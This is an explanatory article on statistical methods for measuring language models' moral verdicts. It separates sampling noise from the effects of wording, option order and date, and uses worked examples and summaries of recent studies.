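# Separating sampling, wording and option-order variance in language models' moral verdicts

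## What is measured when a language model gives a moral verdict

Large language models generate the text in chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. People ask these models for moral advice, and researchers test whether they recommend actions such as breaking a promise to prevent a harm or reporting a friend who cheats. A typical study gives the model a short case with two courses of action, asks which is right, and counts the answers.

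A model's moral verdict depends on more than the case. The model can give different answers to the same question because it generates text partly by chance. Its answer can also change with the wording of the question or the order of the two options. A study that does not separate these influences can report far more certainty than its results support, or attribute to the model a preference that came from how the question was asked.

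### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a score for every token that might come next, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This draw, called sampling, is the usual reason ChatGPT gives different replies to the same question, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by the AI company Thinking Machines.

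A prompt, the full text sent to the model, fixes a probability distribution over possible answers, and each call to the model draws one answer from it. If a prompt gives a 70% chance of an answer in favour of telling the truth and a 30% chance of one in favour of a white lie, a single call returns one of those answers without showing how likely it was.

Temperature reshapes the probabilities before the software draws a token, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities as the model computed them. Lower values favour the more likely tokens, and higher values make the probabilities more even. For example, two candidate tokens at 70% and 30% become roughly 84% and 16% at temperature 0.5, and 60% and 40% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. In theory this gives the same output every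 time, but hosted models still vary a little because the load on the server changes the arithmetic.

Many current models do not let users control the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* requires users to leave temperature out of their requests. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI did not let users set it for GPT-5. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 accepts the setting but ignores it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that R1, sent the same prompt twice at temperature 0, reached the same correct answer by different derivations, and the amount of reasoning differed by about 13%. Researchers have to ask such a model the same question repeatedly to learn how often it gives each answer.

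### Verdicts, verdict rates and refusals

Here, a dilemma is one moral case put to a model, and the verdict is the option that the model's answer endorses. "Sam should tell the manager" and "honesty matters more here, so report it" express the same verdict in different words. So do a "yes" to "do you approve of reporting it?" and a "no" to "do you oppose reporting it?". A matching rule, a human reader or a second model must therefore extract the verdict from the text. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, had models state their decisions in free text and used a separate model, the judge, to transcribe each one as a verdict. A judge from a second model family repeated the work, and the two judges agreed on 99.3% of the transcriptions that both had scored.

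Some answers contain no verdict. The model may set out both sides without choosing, or it may decline to discuss the case. Huang records "no clear commitment" and policy refusals as separate categories. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) dropped invalid answers and entered 0.5 where no valid answer was left, so a model that never gave a valid answer looked the same as one whose answers were evenly split.

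The way refusals are counted changes the results. Suppose that, of 100 answers, 60 favour telling the manager, 20 favour silence and 20 are refusals. Telling the manager then accounts for 60% of all answers, but 75% of those that give a verdict. Here, the verdict rate means the share of all answers to one exact prompt, including refusals, that endorse a designated option. In this example it is 0.60, and any report should give the 20% refusal rate alongside it. Anthropic's interface marks refusals with a separate code, and users of Claude Fable 5.2 can choose to have declined requests passed to an older Claude model. A researcher who turns this option on for a moral survey will be combining two models' verdicts and attributing them to one.

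A repeat is an independent answer to an identical prompt under identical settings. Each repeat needs a new conversation, because a model that has its earlier answer in context may follow it. Huang's trials meet this requirement because each is a single request with no memory of the others. They run at temperature 1, without tools and, for most models, without further instructions.

### The variance and standard error of a yes/no answer

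An answer scores 1 if it endorses the designated option and 0 otherwise. The true verdict rate, *p*, is the share of answers that would endorse that option over an endless run of repeats, which is also the average score.

Variance is the average squared distance from the average. A score of 1 turns up with probability *p* and lies 1 − *p* away from the average; a score of 0 turns up with probability 1 − *p* and lies *p* away. Hence

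variance = *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is on the same scale as the scores. A verdict rate of *p* gives a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). At a rate of 0.5, the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the largest possible values. At 0.9, the variance is 0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.3. At 0 or 1, every answer is the same, so both are zero. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Reliability* treats *p*(1 − *p*) as irreducible noise, because even someone who knew *p* exactly could not predict a single answer with less expected squared error than this.

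Averaging does help. The share observed in *n* independent repeats has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and its standard deviation has a name of its own, the standard error:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With a reasonable number of repeats, the observed share falls within two standard errors of *p* about 95% of the time.

| Repeats | Standard error at *p* = 0.5 | at *p* = 0.7 | at *p* = 0.9 |
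|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.145 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

Halving the error takes four times as many repeats. Researchers do not know the true rate *p*, so they usually estimate the error from the observed share, which is unreliable when that share is near 0 or 1. For example, ten identical answers give an estimated error of zero, but a model with a true rate of 0.8 gives ten identical answers about 11% of the time.

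Some models allow a temperature of 0, which removes sampling noise, but Miller advises against using it in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). At temperature 0 a one-token answer always goes to the likelier side, so a model that leans 51 to 49 looks the same as one that leans 99 to 1. Two of Miller's calculations, repeated in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), show how this distorts the results. If a model's rates on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance is 1/12. At temperature 0 every rate becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions rises to 1/4. The average can change too. Rates spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 average 2/3, but three quarters of them are above one half, so at temperature 0 the average becomes 3/4.

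### One dilemma in four prompts

All of this concerns one exact prompt, but the same moral question can be written as many different prompts. Here is an invented dilemma in two wordings.

- Wording 1: "Sam learns that a close friend at work claimed expenses for a trip that never happened. What should Sam do: tell the manager, or say nothing?"
- Wording 2: "A colleague who is also Sam's close friend was paid back for travel that did not take place, and Sam has found out. Which is the right choice for Sam: tell the manager, or say nothing?"

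Each wording can also end with the options the other way round, "say nothing, or tell the manager". That makes four prompts. Suppose the true verdict rates for telling the manager are these (the numbers are invented too):

| | "Tell the manager" printed first | "Say nothing" printed first |
|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Wording 2 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

The table shows all three sources of variation. Sampling makes answers differ between repeats within a cell. Wording changes the rate by 0.22 between the rows, and option order changes it by 0.14 between the columns.

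A researcher who sends only the top left prompt, 100 times, gets a standard error of 0.04 and reports a rate of roughly 0.72 to 0.88. With 10,000 repeats the range shrinks to 0.79 to 0.81. That range is correct for the top left prompt, but the average over all four prompts is 0.62, well below it, and most answers to the bottom right prompt give the opposite verdict. Repeating one prompt makes the estimate for that prompt more precise but gives no information about how the model answers other prompts.

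The same point can go into a formula. The four rates have a variance of 0.017 around their average of 0.62, of which wording contributes 0.0121 and order 0.0049. If a researcher picks one of the four prompts at random and sends it *n* times, the result varies around 0.62 with

variance = 0.017 + 0.219/*n*,

where 0.219 is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four prompts. Ten repeats give a standard deviation of 0.20, a hundred give 0.14, and ten thousand give 0.13. Beyond the first hundred or so, the money would be better spent on a different prompt. Using both option orders equally often, which researchers call counterbalancing, removes the average effect of order at the cost of one more prompt per wording. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes it as standard practice.

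The same limit applies to dilemmas as to prompts, even in large studies. Huang collected answers to 20 dilemmas and based each comparison on at most 18 of them. The study's margins of error come from the spread between dilemmas because, in Huang's words, "1.35 million calls buy stable cell estimates, not degrees of freedom". The calls give a precise estimate of how each model responds to those dilemmas in those forms, but not of how it would respond to other dilemmas.

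Whether two wordings ask the same question is partly a matter of judgment. Both versions of Sam's case are meant to ask the same thing, but a reader could object that "was paid back" sounds milder than "claimed expenses" and so changes the moral facts a little. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) faced this problem when they varied the point of view in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. In their tests, 37.9% of dilemmas kept their verdict under superficial edits but lost it when the narrator changed. They do not attribute this to noise alone, because a story told by one party to a conflict can suggest a different social situation.

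Finally, stance means what a model favours on a dilemma once the effects of wording, order and sampling are set aside, if anything remains. In Sam's case, the obvious candidate is the average of 0.62, though a model would also average 0.62 if it always recommended telling the manager under one wording and did so only 24% of the time under the other, and it is far from clear that such a model has a stance.

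### Where the question comes from

Survey researchers had already found these problems with human respondents. Huang traces the background from Schuman and Presser (1981) on question wording, through Krosnick and Alwin (1987) on the order of response options, to Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski (2000) on the psychology of answering surveys. This literature shows that a recorded answer depends on both the respondent and the questionnaire. People's moral judgments also shift with the order of the scenarios and with the wording, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* treats it as unsettled whether models' judgments shift more than people's do.

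The statistical tools come from reliability theory, the branch of psychology that studies whether a test gives the same result when applied twice. Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser extended it in 1963 into generalizability theory, which divides the error in a score among its sources. Stanford AIMS Lab likens sampling noise in language models to the difference between two sittings of the same exam, and sensitivity to the prompt to the effect of changing the exam's format. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) applied psychologists' routine checks, such as alternate forms of a test and reversed answer options, to models' results on tests of sexism, racism and morality.

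Large surveys of models' moral beliefs began in 2023, when Scherrer and colleagues questioned 28 models. They varied the form of the question and the order of the options, but much of the later work on models' values has been less careful. Didenko and colleagues reviewed fourteen instruments for measuring the value or cultural orientation of language models and found that only three reported statistics on how well their results replicate. Several of the others, including the widely followed CDEval, relied on the untested assumption that a model would answer the same way when asked again.

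## Variation when the same prompt is repeated

Psychologists check whether a test is reliable by giving it to the same people twice. They have to choose the gap carefully, because people may repeat answers they remember from a day earlier, and their views may change over a year. A language model called through an API keeps no memory of earlier calls, so a researcher can ask it the same question a thousand times in an hour without one answer affecting the next. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, therefore treats retesting a model as a way to measure the spread of answers that one input produces, rather than to check whether a trait lasts, which is its purpose with people.

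Test-retest variance here means the variance of a model's verdicts when the same prompt is repeated before the provider changes the system. For a yes/no verdict it is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a "yes". Lin's definition also includes the effects of unannounced updates by the provider, but those need to be treated separately because more repeats on the same day cannot reveal them.

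Chat websites may carry memory or custom instructions from one conversation into the next, so repeats there may not be independent. Lin therefore recommends using the API. Some research software also stores each reply and returns the stored copy when the same prompt is repeated, so the replies match perfectly but don't show how much the model's answers vary.

In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) typed 90 short moral scenarios into the public chat sites of six models, five times within five hours and in a different order each time. They measured agreement between runs with an intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between scenarios. It would be 1 if every run gave the same ratings, and it ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4. But each run took place in a single conversation,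 so a scenario followed different earlier answers each time. The disagreement between runs therefore includes an effect of scenario order as well as sampling.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) used models to simulate 340 survey respondents and sent each respondent's prompt ten times without changes. On two survey questions, the intraclass correlation was 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.97 on both for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.98 on both for Gemini 3 Flash. These are survey answers, not moral verdicts, but the differences between models are too large to justify applying one model's noise estimate to another.

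### How often two repeats disagree

Suppose a model endorses telling the manager with probability *p*. Two repeats disagree if the first endorses it and the second does not, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or if the reverse happens, which has the same probability. Hence

probability that two repeats disagree = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

At a verdict rate of 90%, a model will contradict itself in 18% of pairs of repeats (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18). The table also shows how often three repeats are not unanimous, which is 3*p*(1 − *p*), and how often a new repeat differs from the majority of three earlier ones. Both quantities matter for reading published studies.

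| Verdict rate | Two repeats disagree | Three repeats not unanimous | Fresh repeat differs from majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 42% | 63% | 39% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 48% | 26% |
| 0.90 | 18% | 27% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 3% | 1% |

All three columns describe the same model with the same amount of noise, but a study can report 27% or 12% depending on which comparison it makes.

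The disagreement rate for two repeats is exactly twice the variance, so half of it estimates the test-retest variance. Two repeats per dilemma are enough if there are many dilemmas. If a model gives different verdicts on the two repeats for 120 of 1,000 dilemmas, its average variance is about 0.06. That average does not show how the variance is distributed across dilemmas. The model could give one verdict about 94% of the time on every dilemma, or it could be evenly split on 240 dilemmas and always give the same verdict on each of the other 760. More repeats per dilemma would distinguish these cases.

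Real models look more like the second case. Huang also asked models to rate each course of action numerically, several times per prompt at temperature 1. Across all models, 40% of the repeated prompts produced the same rating every time, ranging from 9.5% to 78.5% depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Huang then separated the variation in ratings across differently phrased questions into noise from repeats and real differences between phrasings. Repeats contributed 9.8% of this variation in the median configuration and 27.9% in the noisiest, GPT-5.6-Luna at low reasoning effort.

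### Separating a wording effect from noise

Researchers often measure sensitivity to wording by asking a question in two ways and counting how often the verdict changes. Some of those changes would have happened anyway. Let the two wordings have verdict rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. One answer to each wording will disagree with probability

*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁) = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 2*p*₁*p*₂.

Two repeats of the first wording disagree with probability 2*p*₁(1 − *p*₁), two repeats of the second with probability 2*p*₂(1 − *p*₂), and the average of these is

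*p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁² − *p*₂².

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves *p*₁² + *p*₂² − 2*p*₁*p*₂, so

disagreement between wordings − average disagreement between repeats = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

In Sam's case, with "tell the manager" printed first, the two wordings had rates of 0.80 and 0.58. Answers to different wordings disagree 45.2% of the time. Repeats disagree 32.0% of the time under the first wording and 48.7% under the second, an average of 40.4%. The difference is 4.8 percentage points, which is the square of the 0.22 gap between the two rates. A researcher who reported that rewording the question changed the verdict in 45% of cases would have the correct count but would be attributing to wording a disagreement that comes mostly from sampling.

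Small wording effects are also hard to see in the disagreement rate, because a change in wording raises it only by the square of the difference in verdict rates. A wording that moves the verdict rate by 10 points adds 1 point to the disagreement rate, and a 30-point move adds 9. Comparing the two verdict rates directly is more sensitive and shows the direction of the change. However, the square of the observed difference is too large on average unless the researcher corrects it for sampling noise.

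With more than two possible verdicts, the excess disagreement is still half the sum of the squared differences between the two wordings' rates for each verdict.

### Everyday dilemmas from Reddit

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared the effect of wording changes with the variation from repeating the same prompt. They used 2,939 posts from early 2025 on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged each post at temperature 0.4, choosing among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post gives too little information.

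Each model judged every original post three times. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of posts, and DeepSeek V3 on 86.6%. The study calls the share of posts without a unanimous verdict the noise floor. For a random 200 posts, each model answered 15 times per post, and the study computed the normalised entropy of those answers. This is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over all five verdicts. The averages were 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.157 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's average is about what it would be if 14 answers agreed and one differed on every post (0.152).

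A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then wrote eleven edited versions of each post. Three were surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Two retold the story from another point of view, one in the first person without the forum's vocabulary and one in the third person about "the main person". Six added a persuasive remark, such as that most people thought the narrator had overreacted. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and judged that all of them kept the central conflict. Each model judged each edited post once, and the verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the most common of the model's three verdicts on the original post.

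| | Noise floor | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Changing the instructions had a large effect too. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared three structured protocols on a sample of 1,200 original and edited posts. One asked for the verdict before the explanation, one asked for the explanation first, and one moved the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task. Verdicts agreed across these protocols only 67.6% of the time. Extended reasoning only slightly increased the share of posts on which Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict under all three protocols, from 67.8% to 69.2%.

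When the models received only the post, with no instruction to judge it, more than half of the verdicts differed from those under a structured protocol. That figure is less reliable because a second model sorted the free-form replies into the five verdicts. On a validation set of 59 replies, the second model's classifications matched one human rater's on 47.5% of replies and the other's on 55.9%, while the two raters matched each other on 67.8%.

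### What the noise floor can and cannot support

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effects of surface edits fall largely within the noise floor and that the effects of changing the point of view exceed it. Sampling noise cannot explain the second result, since 24.3% is far more than it could produce in any of the four models. However, some of the point-of-view flips may be due to a change of instructions rather than the narrator's voice. The original posts came with instructions that used the forum's own labels, while the first-person and third-person versions came with different instructions and labels, and the protocol mattered a great deal elsewhere in the study.

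The conclusion about surface edits depends on two numbers that measure different things. The noise floor is the share of posts where three runs were not unanimous. The flip rate is how often one new run differs from the majority verdict of three runs. Noise alone makes the noise floor larger than the flip rate, as the table of disagreement rates shows. With two possible verdicts, the flip rate from noise alone is between one third and two thirds of the noise floor. This range remains a good approximation with five verdicts because complete three-way splits were rare.

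On that basis, noise alone would flip about 3% to 5.5% of verdicts across the four models, compared with the 7.5% that flipped after surface edits. For GPT-4.1, the expected range is 1.3% to 2.6% and the observed rate was 7.3%, so the surface edits almost certainly changed some of its verdicts. For DeepSeek, the expected range is 4.5% to 8.9%, which includes the observed 8.2%. A fourth run of the original posts, scored in the same way as the edited ones, could settle how many of the flips are due to noise.

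By the identity above, a flip rate equal to a properly matched floor would show only that the average squared change in verdict rates is small. Wording could still affect verdicts, because a typical shift of 10 percentage points would add only about 1 point to the flip rate.

The protocol results need their own noise floor because the 1,200 posts contained equal numbers of four verdicts, whereas 55.6% of verdicts in the full collection blamed the other party. Verdicts blaming the other party were the most stable, flipping 8.9% of the time under edits, compared with 54.0% for "no one at fault". The balanced sample therefore has a larger share of unstable posts, and its repeats would disagree more than 8.3% of the time. This probably does not fully explain a disagreement of almost a third, but it means that the 8.3% cannot simply be subtracted from that figure.

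The study also found that posts with noisier verdicts flipped more often after an edit. The main analysis used separate runs to measure noise and count flips, and found correlations between the two from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva interpret this as a sign that edits push ambiguous cases toward one verdict or another. They may well be right, but a noisy post would flip more often even if the edit did nothing, because its repeats disagree more often. To show that edits affect ambiguous posts more, the analysis would have to subtract each post's rate of disagreement between repeats from its flip rate.

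### Why temperature zero hides the problem

Setting the temperature to 0, where a model allows it, makes repeats agree almost perfectly without changing the model's probabilities. The researcher sees one possible answer repeatedly and learns nothing about the others, which Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) call "fixed randomness" in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* They had three models pick the best of several answers to test questions, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.25. Agreement between the three models ranged from 0.167 to 1.000 across the 100 rounds, so a study that used only one round could have reported either figure as a stable finding.

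When a model writes out its reasoning, its verdict at temperature 0 may not be the one it gives most often across repeated samples. Suppose a model opens its answer to Sam's dilemma with loyalty 55% of the time, and recommends telling the manager in 45% of those answers. The other 45% of the time it opens with honesty, and recommends telling the manager in 95% of those answers. Its verdict rate for telling the manager is 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.95, or about 0.68. At temperature 0 the software picks the likelier option at each step, so the answer opens with loyalty and recommends saying nothing.

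Temperature 0 also distorts comparisons between wordings. When the answer is a single word, two wordings that produce a given verdict at rates of 0.51 and 0.49 under sampling give opposite verdicts every time, while two with rates of 0.95 and 0.55 give the same one.

The small effect of server load on the arithmetic matters most when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a recipe where the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 and "butter" with probability 0.499. A rounding difference is enough to put "butter" ahead, and the rest of the text may then change too. Joshi and colleagues distinguish identical output from distributional reproducibility, where individual answers differ but the frequency of each answer stays the same. Measuring a verdict rate requires distributional reproducibility, which only repeated sampling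 can check.

### The same prompt on another day

Repeats from one session all come from whatever system the provider was running at the time. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) found by accident that answers to the same prompt can differ considerably between sessions. Himmelreich asked GPT-4o about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever saves several people from a runaway trolley but kills one. On 5 March 2026, 30.3% of 1,000 answers were "yes" to pulling the lever. On 14 March, Himmelreich sent the identical prompt 100 more times as part of a comparison of wordings, and only 14% of the answers were "yes". Both sets of calls used the same dated model snapshot and the same default settings.

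Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap. If the true rate had been the same on both days, a gap this wide would occur less than once in a thousand attempts. The first session, on 5 March, had a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so its 95% interval ran from roughly 27% to 33%. This was a good estimate of the rate that day but not of the rate on 14 March.

On 14 March, 17% of answers said "no", 48% discussed the case without a clear answer and 21% were refusals, so the fall does not mean that GPT-4o had simply switched to answering "no". Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filtering, which operates outside the model, but cannot confirm it. The study did not record the system fingerprint, a code from OpenAI's interface that identifies the configuration behind each answer.

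Other models have been steadier. When Huang re-sent identical prompts, 98.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers matched after two weeks, and 97.5% of Claude Haiku 4.5's matched after four. For GPT-5.6-Luna, only 85.6% matched after 3 to 14 days, but its average position on the dilemmas moved by 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, as would be expected from sampling noise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to refuse two dilemmas about a vet that it had previously answered, although the model's name had not changed.

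A single retest after a delay cannot distinguish these cases. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) asked models to choose between competing values, repeated some of the questions three to four weeks later, and reported the share of matching choices. It interprets a low share as random instability, but a change in the system during those weeks would also lower the share. The identity for two wordings also applies to two dates, so answers from different dates disagree more often than same-day repeats by the square of the change in the verdict rate. Estimating that change requires several repeats on each date.

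Date is therefore a separate facet from repeat. Every session should include every wording and option order. If Himmelreich had sent one wording on 5 March and another on 14 March, the 16-point drop would have looked like an effect of wording. A study that makes a claim about GPT-4o in general needs sessions on several dates, and its margin of error should reflect the variation in results between dates. A study with one session can still report a precise verdict rate if it gives the date as part of the result.

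## Variation when the wording changes

Repeats show how much a model's answers vary under one exact prompt. To measure the effect of wording, a researcher has to phrase the same dilemma in several ways, send each version many times and compare the verdict rates. Between-wording variance is the variance of the true verdict rates across all the wordings the researcher would accept as asking the same question. Its square root, the between-wording standard deviation, is roughly how far the rate under a typical wording lies from the average over wordings. Option order should be the same for every wording, or counterbalanced within each, to keep its effect separate from that of wording.

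### Why the raw spread is too large

An observed rate based on *n* repeats misses the true one by a sampling error with variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. These errors are independent from one wording to the next, so they push the observed rates further apart. On average,

variance of observed rates = between-wording variance + average of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

Suppose five wordings all have a true rate of 0.64, so wording has no effect. With 10 repeats each, the observed rates will have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, and the highest and lowest of the five will differ by about 35 points on average. With 100 repeats, the average gap is still about 11 points. A study that reports only the gap between its highest and lowest wording will therefore find one even when wording has no effect, and adding more wordings makes the gap larger.

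If a model answers each wording only once, sampling variance cannot be separated from wording variance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares this to the fixed-effect fallacy in experimental psychology, in which an analysis leaves out one source of random variation and attributes its variance to the remaining sources. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from standard tests of knowledge and reasoning with typos, padding and paraphrases, and found that these changes account for up to half of the variance in whether a model answers correctly. Because they ran each prompt only once, they describe their measure as an upper bound on the effect of the changes.

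### Subtracting the sampling noise

The correction rearranges the formula above. Compute the variance of the observed rates, subtract the sampling variance expected from the number of repeats, and replace a negative result with zero:

between-wording variance ≈ max(0, variance of observed rates − average of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Statisticians call this a method-of-moments estimate, because it sets an observed quantity equal to its expected value and solves for the unknown part.

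In an invented example, a teacher named Dana learns that a colleague secretly raised a pupil's exam mark. A researcher asks a model whether Dana should report it, using five wordings and repeating each 100 times.

| | Observed rate for reporting | Squared distance from the mean | *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 0.9 | 0.0676 | 0.09 |
| Wording 2 | 0.8 | 0.0256 | 0.16 |
| Wording 3 | 0.7 | 0.0036 | 0.21 |
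| Wording 4 | 0.5 | 0.0196 | 0.25 |
| Wording 5 | 0.3 | 0.1156 | 0.21 |
| Total | 3.2 | 0.2320 | 0.92 |

The mean rate is 3.2/5 = 0.64. The variance of the observed rates is 0.2320/4 = 0.058. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.92/5 = 0.184, so the expected sampling variance with 100 repeats is about 0.0018. Subtracting this leaves a between-wording variance of 0.056, which is a standard deviation of about 0.24.

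The correction matters a great deal with few repeats but hardly at all with 100. If the five rates in the table were the true rates and the researcher had collected one answer per wording, the observed variance would average 0.058 + 0.184 = 0.242, more than four times the real variance between the wordings.

With few repeats, the correction also needs a small change. When calculated from observed rates, *p*(1 − *p*) is too small on average, and dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes this bias. The change raises the sampling part by about 1% at 100 repeats, but by a quarter at five. With one repeat, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate, since a single answer contains no information about sampling noise.

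The variance estimate is negative when the observed rates happen to lie closer together than sampling alone would usually put them. For a single dilemma, zero is then the sensible estimate. A researcher averaging over many dilemmas should keep the negative values until the average is taken, because replacing each with zero would bias the average upward.

The example also shows how the variance of single answers divides. Pool all 500 answers and ignore the wordings: the rate is 0.64 and the variance is 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.2304. This splits exactly into two parts:

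0.2304 = 0.184 within wordings + 0.0464 between wordings.

The between part is 0.2320/5, while the earlier calculation divided 0.2320 by 4. Dividing by 5 is right for describing only these five wordings, and it makes the two parts add up to the total. Dividing by 4 estimates the variance in the larger set of wordings from which the five came. The mean of the five sampled rates is always closer to those rates than the mean of the larger set is, so the squared distances come out too small, and the smaller divisor corrects for this on average. Neither divisor removes sampling noise, which still has to be subtracted.

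Wording accounts for a fifth of the variance of a single answer in this example (0.0464 of 0.2304). In an average of 100 repeats, though, wording contributes about 30 times as much variance as sampling. Researchers who report wording's share of the variance therefore have to state whether it applies to single answers or to averages.

In this example, two answers differ 36.8% of the time when the wording is the same and 48.4% of the time when it is different.

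### Gaps of up to 99 points

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) applied a correction of this kind to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model played an AI agent at work. After a scripted history, the model made one decision by either taking a specific action or not taking it.

There were three dilemmas. In one, an agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak, but its instructions are to wait for legal review. In another, a support agent has to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who earlier said they couldn't afford it. In the third, a customer asks a financial service about its use of data, and the agent can either answer directly or follow its instructions and link to the privacy policy.

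Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of each dilemma, rewording the whole scenario but keeping the numbers and every morally relevant feature the same. They crossed these with five levels of stakes, such as a larger spill or a more expensive upgrade. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times at temperature 0.7, which gave 2,500 answers per model and dilemma.

Their stability score starts from the between-wording variance at each level of stakes:

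*S* = 1 − √(average over levels of between-wording variance/0.30).

The 0.30 is the largest variance that five rates can have with a divisor of 4, reached when three wordings always produce the action and two never do. A score of 1 means that wording made no detectable difference, and 0 means the most extreme split. Because of the square root, the score falls quickly as the variance first rises above zero. For example, a between-wording standard deviation of 0.05 lowers it to 0.91.

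Dana's dilemma can be treated as a single level of stakes. Libert and colleagues estimate the sampling variance from the mean rate, which here gives 0.64 × 0.36/100 = 0.0023. This is the variance expected from sampling if all the wordings shared one rate. The corrected variance is then 0.0557, and *S* = 1 − √(0.0557/0.30), or about 0.57. Using the average of the five separate sampling variances (0.0018) gives the same score to two decimals. For comparison, Llama 3.3 scored 0.59 on the data-policy dilemma.

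The score has a slight downward bias because the calculation replaces negative variance estimates with zero at each level before averaging. A model with a rate of 0.5 under every wording would score roughly 0.95 instead of 1. The bias is too small to affect the main result, but it is a reason not to read much into the difference between 0.95 and 1.

The most striking results are the largest gaps between two wordings at the same level of stakes.

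| Model | Largest gap between wordings, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88 |
| GLM 5.1 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 |
| Llama 3.3 | 73 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 55 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 46 |

Each figure is the largest of 15 gaps, one for each level of each dilemma, so it describes a model's worst case and not its typical behaviour. Sampling noise cannot explain these figures. With 100 repeats per wording, noise alone would rarely produce a largest gap above 25 points, and even Mistral's is well above that.

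The same models were very stable on other dilemmas. On the chemical leak, Llama 3.3 scored 1.00 on a measure that combines stability with three other properties, which is possible only if its stability was also close to 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 there but 0.21 on the data-policy dilemma. Between-wording variance thus depends on both the model and the dilemma, and an estimate from one dilemma does little to predict the variance on another.

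Very large gaps may also come from dilemmas where the verdict depends on a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% of the time at the highest. If a rewording changed the price at which the model switches, then at a price in the middle the model could recommend the upgrade nearly always under one wording and almost never under another. The gap would be real, but it would come from a modest shift in the switching price. Libert and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that none of the nine models has a coherent policy across the three dilemmas, though they leave open whether a hidden policy underlies the variation.

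### Studies that found little effect

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, by contrast, Madur (2026) rejected the hypothesis that rewording produces non-trivial changes of verdict. Madur gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, ten moral scenarios in two wordings each, with reasoning off or at its minimum and again with light reasoning. In both modes, every model gave both wordings the same verdict on at least nine of the ten scenarios.

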